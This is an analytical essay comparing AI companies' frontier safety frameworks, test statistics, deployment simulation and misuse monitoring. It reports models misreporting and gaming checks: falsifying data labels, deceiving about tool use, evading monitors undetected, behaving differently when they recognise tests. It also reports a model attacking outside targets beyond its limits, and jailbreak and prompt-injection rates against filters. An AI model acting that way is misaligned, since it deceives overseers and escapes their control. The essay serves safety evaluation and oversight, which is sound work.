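Anthropic used to have the most rule-like policy of the three. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, it could release a model if the model was far enough from the next capability threshold, or if the safeguards for AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) were in place and a follow-up assessment showed that the model did not need stronger ones. Anthropic dropped that structure in February 2026.

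The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), still has capability thresholds, including the two that Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 (known chemical and biological weapons) and CB-2 (new ones). The policy defines CB-2 more specifically than the system cards do. The weapons must be able to do at least as much damage as COVID-19, and a team with millions of dollars must be able to use the model in place of one of the few hundred specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. The policy also keeps the name ASL-3 for the protections that Anthropic promises to maintain for CB-1, including filters, access controls and rewards for people who report jailbreaks.

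The big change is what happens at CB-2. Anthropic commits to applying protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. It also recommends that the whole industry meet a higher standard at this threshold, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following that standard alone, so crossing the threshold doesn't oblige it to do so.

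Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without safeguards, and lower Tracked Capability Levels for significant but less severe risks. It also sets "alert thresholds", which a model is meant to reach before a critical level. An alert leads to a closer assessment and a response plan. If the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply be to move the alert threshold. That makes sense if Google set the threshold too low, but outsiders couldn't be sure this was the reason unless they knew about every such change.

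ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms, reports in *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework* that an internal governance body must approve a safety case before any broad release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. But Google DeepMind's framework itself calls for a safety case only when a model has reached a critical level.

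Google and OpenAI both let a rival's behaviour affect how much protection they require. Google may count a release as adding little risk if other public models are about as capable and have few safeguards. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, but it must announce the change, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. OpenAI's version is better because outsiders would at least know that the requirements had been relaxed.

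### When the tests can't settle the question

A company gives a model a precautionary rating when it can't show that the model is below a threshold, even though it hasn't shown that the model is above it. OpenAI gave GPT-5 a precautionary High rating without "definitive evidence". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet Californian and European law, explains that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score on them doesn't prove that it has.

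Anthropic has had the same difficulty. In a post about its new policy, Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but those tests can't show that the risk is high either. It supported a large laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are out by the time they finish.

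Precautionary safeguards for a High model block some legitimate biology, and a rating based on inconclusive tests is a poor argument for asking governments or rivals to act, as Anthropic found. Precaution is still the right default when a mistake could kill thousands of people, while a needless filter mostly wastes researchers' time.

OpenAI applies the default less strictly at the next level up. Its *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that the models passed neither of the two indicative thresholds for Critical in biology, and concludes that OpenAI need not treat the models as Critical. Yet the company describes its test results as a lower bound on what a model can do. If so, two low scores are some evidence that a model is below Critical, but they don't rule out that it has reached that level.

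The best record of a precautionary rating that later evidence settled comes from cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. As testing continued, Astra scored 100% on an existing test of turning known software flaws into attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a well-protected browser. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. OpenAI released the model two days later, with its most advanced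 cyber abilities limited to a small group of testers.

Less than four weeks passed between the first doubt and the release. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified what safeguards would meet a Critical standard, and the blog ailabwatch had pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the company had not yet done so. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release and added substantial protections. In the company's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI designed those protections for this model and then judged them sufficient. A standard written beforehand would have been a harder test because Astra could have failed it.

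### How a company should lower a rating

A precautionary rating should be open to correction in both directions, and OpenAI reportedly lowered GPT-5's rating later. But its framework has no procedure for lowering a rating. The case for lowering one would presumably go in a new Capabilities Report to the advisory group and then to the chief executive, who has a commercial reason to welcome it because the model would no longer require High safeguards.

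The evidence needed to lower a risk rating should depend on why the company gave that rating. OpenAI rated GPT-5 High because it couldn't rule out that the model could meaningfully help novices, so only evidence that does rule this out should be enough. A lack of known attacks wouldn't be enough, because it may only show that the filters worked.

Low scores from a well-run test of the helpful-only model would help support a low risk rating, provided the testers had tried hard to get its best performance. With newer models, the testers would also need to show that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could do this in tests without being detected.

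A laboratory trial with real novices would be stronger evidence, but it has to be large. If 30 novices try a harmless equivalent of a dangerous procedure with the model's help and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take about 300 novices and no successes. Few trials in this field are close to that size, so a company would have to combine a smaller trial with other evidence, such as experts' ratings of a sample of the answers that real users received or that the filters blocked.

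When OpenAI reconsiders an old model, it should not lower the rating on the grounds that the model seems harmless compared with the better ones rivals will probably offer by then. OpenAI defines High relative to the tools of 2021, so newer chatbots don't change whether a model meets the definition. They might justify lighter safeguards under the clause about rivals, but then OpenAI should use that clause and accept its conditions. It should also publish its reason for lowering any rating and let an outside expert check it, because a lower rating removes protection based on a judgement that only insiders can examine.

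### What would prove GPT-5's safeguards wrong

In its summary of GPT-5's safeguards, OpenAI makes two claims. The robustness claim is that users cannot cause severe harm through the routes in the company's threat model. The enforcement claim is that if the safeguards fail to block harmful help, OpenAI will detect it and respond before severe harm results.

Both claims depend on the meaning of "severe harm", which the Preparedness Framework defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The *Frontier Governance Framework* sets a much lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion. If a user poisoned three people with the model's help, that would not disprove either claim under either definition. It would still be a terrible failure, but the company would have to deal with it under other policies.

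The robustness claim depends on users being unable to get the dangerous ability out of the model. It would therefore fail if a real user got complete, usable help with a step where, according to the threat model, novices would get stuck, and engineers could repeat the method on the current system. This is true even if nobody used the help to build anything. A single bad answer that nobody can reproduce is weaker evidence against the claim. By this standard, the jailbreak that the UK AI Security Institute found before GPT-5's release counted against the claim until OpenAI patched it.

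If the model caused harm by a route that OpenAI hadn't modelled, such as by helping novices obtain materials, this would not contradict the robustness claim, but it would show that the threat model was wrong. A company should treat this as at least as serious as a jailbreak, because every test built on that threat model would be aimed at the wrong step.

The enforcement claim would fail if someone found a harmful conversation weeks later, in old records or through a police inquiry, after the user had received everything he needed. It would also fail if the monitor flagged the conversation promptly but nobody opened it. In both cases the claim would fail even if no harm followed, because only luck or the user's incompetence would have prevented it.

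OpenAI doesn't know how much time it has to catch misuse. The Preparedness Framework says monitors must do so "within an acceptable time frame" but gives no figure. It does list some things a company could measure, including how fast human reviewers respond and how long it takes to patch a known jailbreak. If the framework set a limit, such as human review of the most serious flags within 24 hours, an ordinary audit could show whether OpenAI had met it. Without a limit, it may be impossible to show that OpenAI responded too late until there has been a disaster.

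In the invented example, the good answers in the flagged conversation are evidence against the robustness claim. If the monitor flagged them the same day and the reviewer suspended the customer at once, the episode supports the enforcement claim, at least for that customer. But once the reviewer closes the case without fixing the filter, the company is relying on the monitor to catch everyone else who uses the method. That is risky with GPT-5 because its refusal training and live filters use the same content categories, so a question that gets past one may also get past the other.

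### Whether live use can reopen a rating

OpenAI's framework provides for a review of the safeguards if there is reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected. It also has a fast track to the advisory group for rare cases in which a severe risk develops quickly, for example because the company's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The group's chair then coordinates an immediate response with the company's leadership. Neither procedure has a deadline, and the framework doesn't specify who may request the fast track. The published rules are therefore vague about how a reviewer would report a suspicion that a model is more capable than its rating.

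The *Frontier Governance Framework* goes further and lists monitoring after release among the sources for OpenAI's risk assessments. For models covered by the EU's AI Act, OpenAI promises a new assessment and an updated report if it has reasonable grounds to think that its case for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined", and a serious incident can be enough. It also checks every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a stronger model within a month. This exception is generous, given that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and people can keep using an older model, with its weaknesses, after a stronger one is released.

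More usefully, OpenAI promises in the same document to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold. The people who review flagged conversations could use those conditions as triggers, but OpenAI doesn't say whether the reviewers see them.

Anthropic reassesses risk mostly at regular intervals, publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how its models' abilities, the threats and the safeguards fit together. Between reports, it uses red teaming, bug bounties and threat intelligence to keep judging how serious jailbreaks are. Anthropic might fix a filter within days, but if a discovery comes just after one report, the next regular account of what it means for overall risk could be six months away. In some circumstances outside experts must review the report, with few or no redactions, and Anthropic says their review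 will be public. The reviewers can embarrass the company, but the announcement doesn't give them the power to stop a release.

Google assesses a new model before its first external release, and assesses a later version if it is more capable in a way that could undermine the case for accepting the risk. Google includes the results of monitoring after release in its analysis "as appropriate", and considers the record of past incidents when it judges the safeguards. But if a customer finds a new way to extract dangerous help, the model hasn't become more capable, so the most clearly defined reason for a new assessment doesn't apply. The description of the assessment process sets no deadline for acting on monitoring results.

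OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the company can write a stricter rule. OpenAI now monitors its own training runs and tests, and if the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rule makes pausing the default when there is doubt, and it makes clear who is responsible. Pausing a public product would cost far more than pausing a training run, so for biological misuse the default might be to block a narrow topic until someone has investigated. That would still be a big improvement on a review with no time limit.

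### The critics, and the case for discretion

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*, Coggins and colleagues (2025) examined what the framework requires of OpenAI and what it only encourages or allows. They found that it calls for evaluating only a small minority of AI risks and allows the chief executive to release models with very dangerous capabilities. The framework's text supports their finding about the chief executive. But a guarantee is a high standard for any voluntary policy, and OpenAI did slow its work on Astra while citing this framework, so the framework seems to influence the company's decisions without binding them.

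*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a post by the blogger thezvi, objects that OpenAI's framework covers only specific, measurable dangers that have already been named. The framework sets thresholds for a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria keep the advisory group's work manageable, but no threshold would apply to an unexpected ability that first appears in live traffic.

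*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the December 2025 assessment that gave Amazon a low mark for escalation, scored twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that adopted every good practice found among the twelve would reach only 52%. Almost none of the companies had put a number on how much risk they would accept or said at what level of capability they would pause development. Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions of their frameworks that were assessed, so their scores are out of date. The scores also measure written policies, and a company with a vague policy may still act carefully. But a reviewer who escalates a finding cannot show that it exceeds the accepted risk if the company hasn't said how much risk it accepts.

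The companies' strongest argument for discretion is scientific. Anthropic tried fixed thresholds for more than two years and found that models approached them without clearly crossing them. A rigid rule would have required a confident answer that the evidence didn't support. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, which is more honest than claiming precision it doesn't have.

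Anthropic also argues that a company which pauses alone may make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then set the pace. It adds that no single company can provide some protections, citing a RAND report's finding that security against the most capable state attackers is not currently possible. The point about security is hard to dispute, but the argument about pausing is more speculative. Anthropic says the situation it fears has not yet arisen, and the argument supports what a company in a race would already want to do.

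Uncertainty about what a biology score means is a good reason to let experts judge it, but it doesn't justify leaving out deadlines or hiding who overruled whom. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases, and its employees can request a summary of the advisory group's recommendation. The public has no right to that summary, so if the chief executive released a model against the group's advice, OpenAI would not have to disclose this in the system card.

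## How well test results predict behaviour after release

A chief executive who accepts a model's residual risk is assuming that the model will behave with customers much as it did with testers. Even if it does, customers will send far more messages than testers did, so a failure too rare to appear in testing may still happen every week.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of some kind of request. The chance that it passes all of n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. If we set that chance to 5% and solve for p, we get a 95% upper limit on the failure rate of about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. After 10,000 tests with no failures, the limit is about three failures in every 10,000 requests.

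Whether that is low enough depends on the traffic. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) says that deployed models handle billions of queries a day. As an illustration, if a service received 2.5 billion messages a day and one in a million was a dangerous request, it would receive 2,500 dangerous requests a day and could have up to 0.75 failures a day, or about 270 a year. To lower the limit to one failure a year, the company would need about 2.7 million clean tests.

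After release, the company can use the same arithmetic to check whether the true failure rate is within the limit. If it is, five or more failures should occur on at most about one day in a thousand, so a reviewer who finds five in one day has good reason to think the tests missed something.

The rule assumes the tests are independent, but they seldom are, because evaluation staff tend to write many versions of a few ideas. If 10,000 prompts are variations on 100 ideas, and the model handles every version of an idea alike, the company has in effect run 100 tests and the limit is 3%. Even a perfect score on the hypothetical company's 300 conversations would have given almost no evidence about other patterns of attack.

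The tests also have to resemble real requests, and a small difference can matter a lot. Apollo Research gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), according to OpenAI. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The 95% upper limit on the falsification rate with the explanation is therefore about 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate without it. A tester who ran the original prompt only 100 times would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

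### Forecasting failures that no test has shown

Jones and colleagues try to get more information out of each test by estimating a query's elicitation probability, the chance that it gets a harmful answer. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query might get 999 refusals and one harmful answer. They estimate the probability by sampling many answers to the query, or by using the probability the model assigns to one particular harmful answer. A thousand queries may all have been refused in testing and still differ greatly in how likely they are to get a harmful answer.

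The method turns each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. Let Q(n) be the score that only one query in n reaches. For the most dangerous queries, the method assumes a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set. They then extend the line to the number of queries expected after release and convert the score back into a probability, p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))). The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics also used to study record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three distributions, and the method assumes the Gumbel distribution.

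In an invented example of the forecast, the tenth most dangerous of 1,000 queries has a one-in-a-million chance (10⁻⁶) of getting a harmful answer, and the most dangerous has a one-in-10,000 chance (10⁻⁴). Moving from the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000 therefore reduces the size of the exponent from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. If the trend follows a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries reduces it by the same factor, to about 2.67 at 10,000 queries and 1.78 at 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries would then get a harmful answer about one time in 60, even though the developer had never seen one.

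To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They made forecasts for four Claude models using 100 to 1,000 of these queries, then checked the forecasts against 10,000 to 90,000 others. For the most dangerous query, the forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores was off by an average of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

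The average error was fiftyfold, but most forecasts were much closer. They fell within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when going from 900 queries to 90,000. Some enormous misses raised the average. Many of those probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was under two percentage points. If a developer forecasts one in a billion and the truth is one in a trillion, the forecast is off by a factor of a thousand, but the error is nothing to worry about. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler one.

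Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact sentence, which is a poor measure of whether a model gives useful help. In a smaller trial on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled up to 500 whole answers per query and counted those that contained a key word. The forecasts were off by only about 1.5-fold on average, and were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

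The chance of getting at least one harmful answer can approach certainty over many queries, even if no single query reliably produces one. This chance is one minus the product of each query's probability of a harmless answer. Forecasts of it, made from 1,000 queries for deployments of up to 500,000 queries, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of about 1,000. Going from 1,000 test queries to 2.5 billion messages would mean extrapolating by a factor of 2.5 million, using a line fitted to ten points. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend that far, but they couldn't check. They also drew the test queries and the "live" queries from the same source and assumed that attackers don't adapt. I would therefore trust a worrying forecast more than a reassuring one.

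### Test scores and live rates side by side

The GPT-5 system card gives paired figures for sycophancy and deception. Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and OpenAI had withdrawn a version of GPT-4o for it earlier that year. OpenAI defines deception as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or the actions it took. The sycophancy figures compare GPT-4o with gpt-5-main, the fast model in the GPT-5 family, and the deception figures compare o3 with gpt-5-thinking.

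| Measurement | Older model | GPT-5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score, fixed test | 0.145 | 0.052 | −64% |
| Sycophancy, early live traffic | not given | not given | −69% (free users), −75% (paid) |
| Deception, impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | −64% |
| Deception, broken browsing tools | 61% | 11% | −82% |
| Deception, missing images | 87% | 9% | −90% |
| Deception, Apollo's adversarial tests | about 8% | about 4% | −50% |
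| Deception, representative conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | −56% |

The two sycophancy results agree well. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward during training, so GPT-5 might have learned to score well without becoming less sycophantic elsewhere. The fall in sycophancy in live traffic is good evidence against that. The two results are close in size partly by luck, though, because the test scored how sycophantic the answers were on messages likely to draw a bad response, while the live figure measured how common sycophancy was in a random sample.

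Every deception test predicted the right direction, but OpenAI's own tests did not predict the absolute rates. In the missing-image test, o3 was deceptive 87% of the time, compared with 4.8% in representative conversations. Apollo's rates were closer, probably by coincidence, since Apollo was deliberately looking for bad behaviour. The representative figures are also imperfect, because they come from a monitor that makes some mistakes and from a near-final version of GPT-5 instead of the released one.

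This suggests that tests predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common better than they predict how often it will occur. But the evidence is weak, because it covers only two behaviours, both of which OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to improve.

A larger comparison is less encouraging. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, examines Challenging Prompts, a set of difficult conversations from live traffic in which earlier models had misbehaved. OpenAI uses these prompts in its system cards. The paper compares results on them with live rates for nine kinds of disallowed content across three model changes, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The prompt results correctly predicted whether the live rate would rise or fall in 16 of 27 cases. Among the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they were right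 in 7, about as often as guessing would be.

That comparison is slightly unfair because three of the six misses concerned extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer in the test, so the test couldn't show a change. Without those cases, the score is 7 out of 10. Some of the other misses are hard to excuse. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the share of unsafe answers to the sexual-content prompts fell from 6.6% to 3.9%, which suggested an improvement, but the live rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies.

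### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues tested an alternative called deployment simulation. They took a random sample of recent conversations with an existing model, cut each one off after a user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grading model then checked the replies for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looked for new kinds. After release, they ran the same grading model on live traffic to see how well the simulation had predicted the new model's behaviour.

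The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations between August 2025 and March 2026. It left out conversations with attached files, as well as those from business customers, developers using OpenAI's programming interface, and anyone who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models.

Simulation predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes and 20 of all 27. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. Forecast and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecaster who simply copied the previous model's rates could expect a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times more common than others.

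Using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast for GPT-5.4 worked surprisingly well. Simulation came closer in only 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall, although it came closer in 8 of the 11 categories where behaviour changed a lot. For example, GPT-5.2 made deceptive statements about its tools in 65 of every 100,000 replies. Simulation forecast a rate of 198 for GPT-5.4, and the actual rate was 207. For fabricated facts, the old rate of 268 was closer to the actual rate of 322 than the simulation's forecast of 127. A developer can't know beforehand which method will be more accurate for a given category.

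The worst error concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. Simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own live conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the live results had to come from the artificial environment. The environment caused most of the large errors, and without its effect the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. Engineers can probably fix much of this, whereas errors caused by unpredictable changes in users' behaviour would have been harder to fix.

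Simulation can also sometimes help find problems that nobody has thought to test for. The researchers found calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1, when they later audited a simulation of that release. Their audit of about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. If the audit always notices a behaviour that appears at least ten times, anything it missed occurs in at most roughly 3 in 100,000 conversations. The calculator hacking result is weak support for that assumption, because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common.

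The timing of the GPT-5.4 forecasts weakens the results somewhat. The team registered its first set on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. Later it corrected two errors that had made the simulation look better. The work is fairly careful, and the team discloses all of this, but only the March forecasts were made before the release, and their advantage over the Challenging Prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

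Coding agents are harder to simulate because one task may involve hundreds of calls to outside tools, which an unreleased model should not repeat on real systems. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools. At first, a judge model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator a copy of the code, records of past tool use and similar aids, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

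OpenAI used this approach before releasing GPT-6 Astra. It replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent, and flagged serious misbehaviour such as deleting cloud data without permission. Astra received 34 flags at that level or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Neither model received a flag at the highest level, for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate of such flags on tasks like these could still be about one in 18,000. OpenAI treats the results mainly as evidence about use inside the company, because outside customers do different work.

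Outside evaluators can't easily repeat any of this, since OpenAI and other developers generally can't share private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. With 100,000 of these conversations, predictions were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They were right 64% of the time about which of two models would behave better. That is weak, but an auditor could use the same conversations to compare models from different companies, which is very hard to do with private data.

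### What changes after release

Forecasts based on old conversations are less reliable when a model gets a new tool, because nobody in those conversations was using it. New tools can also change how a model behaves on a familiar task. OpenAI planted a forbidden but tempting target in a set of very difficult hacking exercises, and GPT-6 Astra never attacked it. The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated exercises in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra went after outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to slip malicious code into open-source projects. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. A company that had only the results of OpenAI's test might have concluded that Astra respects such limits.

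Long conversations also make prediction harder. Williams and colleagues regenerate only one reply, and in early experiments they found that simulating more didn't meaningfully improve their estimates. That may well be true of average rates, but a test of single replies could easily miss a drawn-out attack like the invented microbiologist's. For mental health, OpenAI now uses simulated users who respond to the model, because some problems may emerge only over long exchanges. After incidents with a long-running agent, OpenAI also concluded that tests should match the mix and length of real tasks, and found that improving on tests built from those incidents led to safer behaviour in live use.

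An attacker, unlike an ordinary user, can keep trying. In one of OpenAI's automated tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material such as a web page. At that rate, an attacker who could make 1,000 independent attempts would have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent. The attacker may learn from each failure, which raises the chance of success, or lose the account, which lowers it. A success rate over a stated number of attempts is therefore more useful than an average rate per attempt. In Gray Swan's test, for example, attacks on Astra succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time over 15 attempts per scenario, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

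Test results also become less predictive over time, because a developer may adjust a model's standing instructions many times after release and the mix of users shifts. Williams and colleagues found that the typical misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although the largest shifts came with new models. They suspect that sampling only the most recent conversations would improve forecasts.

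### Models that recognise a test

To measure how easily a model can tell a test from real use, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 99–100% of transcripts from ordinary tests as tests, often because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions. It labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests.

A model that can recognise a test when asked does not always think about being tested unprompted. In tests for scheming, GPT-5.2 mentioned in its written reasoning that it was being evaluated in about 27% of runs, compared with 0.018% of live conversations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that this kind of awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests. So a low rate of misbehaviour in a recognisable test might reflect how the model generally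 behaves, or only how it behaves when tested.

GPT-6 Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much reasoning it could do. Apollo had only three days to test the model and concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment. That seems right to me, and it also applies to the falsified labels.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse, because a model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be careless when it expects no real consequences. Astra often considered that the UK institute's hacking exercises might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how far this affected Astra's willingness to attack. If Astra attacks only when it correctly believes that an exercise is simulated, the 60 runs are much weaker evidence of danger.

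Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested, but this advantage may be shrinking. In the Codex simulation, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of evaluation in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI dropped every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so the difference between the two models doesn't seem to depend on those tasks. However, tasks in which a model recognised the test without mentioning it in its reasoning would not have been dropped.

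### Requests too rare for a random sample

Deployment simulation in its present form is nearly useless for assessing the risk of biological weapons. OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. In the traffic example, one message in a million is a dangerous request, and at most three in ten billion get a harmful answer. A random sample of a million messages would contain about one dangerous request, and the model would probably refuse it. The study also has no category specific to chemical or biological weapons among its 20.

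To get around this, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. In the traffic example, four days would supply 10,000 dangerous requests. The developer could replay all of them with the new model before release, count the failures, and use the method of Jones and colleagues to look for requests that came close to working. This would give a far better forecast than prompts invented by the evaluation staff. But the developer can only replay the dangerous requests it knows about, so the forecast would leave out any attack that the old model's monitor had missed.

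## How test findings are used to monitor live use

A developer has to recognise the dangerous requests in its traffic before it can replay or block them. OpenAI does this with the same taxonomy it used to train and test GPT-5, so a tester's transcript and a customer's conversation can be given the same label.

### From a test category to a live rule

OpenAI checks all traffic through gpt-5-thinking and its smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, in two tiers. The checks cover the user's messages, the model's calls to outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier first decides whether the content is related to biology. If it is, a slower reasoning model assigns the answer to a category of the taxonomy, which determines whether the user may see it. Sorting by topic first saves time and money because the reasoning model doesn't have to run on unrelated content.

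The treatment depends on the category. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it was building a programme to give vetted life-science customers more help in one of the three categories.

| Category | GPT-5's training | Live monitor | Vetted customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weaponization | Refuse | Block | Still blocked |
| High-risk dual use | Withhold detailed, actionable help | Block | Detailed answers |
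| Low-risk dual use | Explain in general terms | Allow | Allowed |

Besides blocking answers, OpenAI scans conversations for users who may be trying to create a biological threat, and experts in such threats help decide whom to ban. It checks whether banned users have come back under other accounts, and in extreme cases it may notify the police. Users who reach GPT-5 through another company's app are harder to deal with, because OpenAI may see only that company's account. OpenAI added an optional field in which the app's developer can identify which user sent a request. OpenAI can then hold back a suspicious user's answers until the monitor has checked them, or reject that user, without cutting off the app's other users.

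Test findings can also be used to test the monitor itself. OpenAI built a deliberately hard test set from jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and from borderline dual-use cases. The reasoning model caught 83.8% of the dangerous examples (its recall), and 64.7% of the examples it flagged were dangerous (its precision). The topic classifier had a recall of 96.0% and a precision of 73.7%. OpenAI chose to favour recall, knowing that the monitor would block some safe answers. These figures come from the launch of ChatGPT agent, an earlier product with the same monitor, and OpenAI didn't repeat the tests for GPT-5. This is a small weakness, since a monitor may do better or worse on a different model's answers.

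A more serious weakness of reusing the test categories is that their gaps carry over to the monitor. The high-risk category covers only self-replicating agents, so the monitor would block detailed help with a toxin only if it counted as weaponization. OpenAI rates biology and chemistry together, but the monitor's first tier, as the company describes it, looks for biology, so a question purely about chemistry might never reach the second tier.

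### Anthropic's filters

Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes classifiers that check requests and answers in real time and block the dangerous ones. More powerful classifiers review the traffic afterwards, when no user is waiting, to find jailbreaks that got through.

Anthropic tested its blocking filters with questions from capability tests. The filters blocked 72.3% of SecureBio's virology exam and 64.6% of WMDP, a public question set used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge. Anthropic did not expect the filters to block everything in either set, because the question writers had left out the most dangerous material. The filters blocked all the material from an internal trial about planning a biological attack. This result is the most relevant, but one would hope for it when a company designs both the trial and the filter around the same threat.

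Anthropic also uses red-team findings to train the filters. It had a language model write variations on known jailbreaks, then trained a classifier on them. To test this, it split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date. Training on the earlier half cut the success rate of prompts in the later half from 11% to 0.53%. So a finding can protect against attacks that nobody has reported yet, although the later prompts came from the same red-teaming exercise and probably resembled the earlier ones more than a stranger's attack a year later would. The retraining also raised the rate of false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

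A newer design from Anthropic's researchers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also has two stages. Classifiers that use little compute screen all the traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to classifiers that use more. OpenAI's first tier, by contrast, sorts by topic. The new classifiers also judge an answer in the context of the whole conversation, which the previous generation did not. That should help against an attack like the invented microbiologist's, in which no single question looks dangerous.

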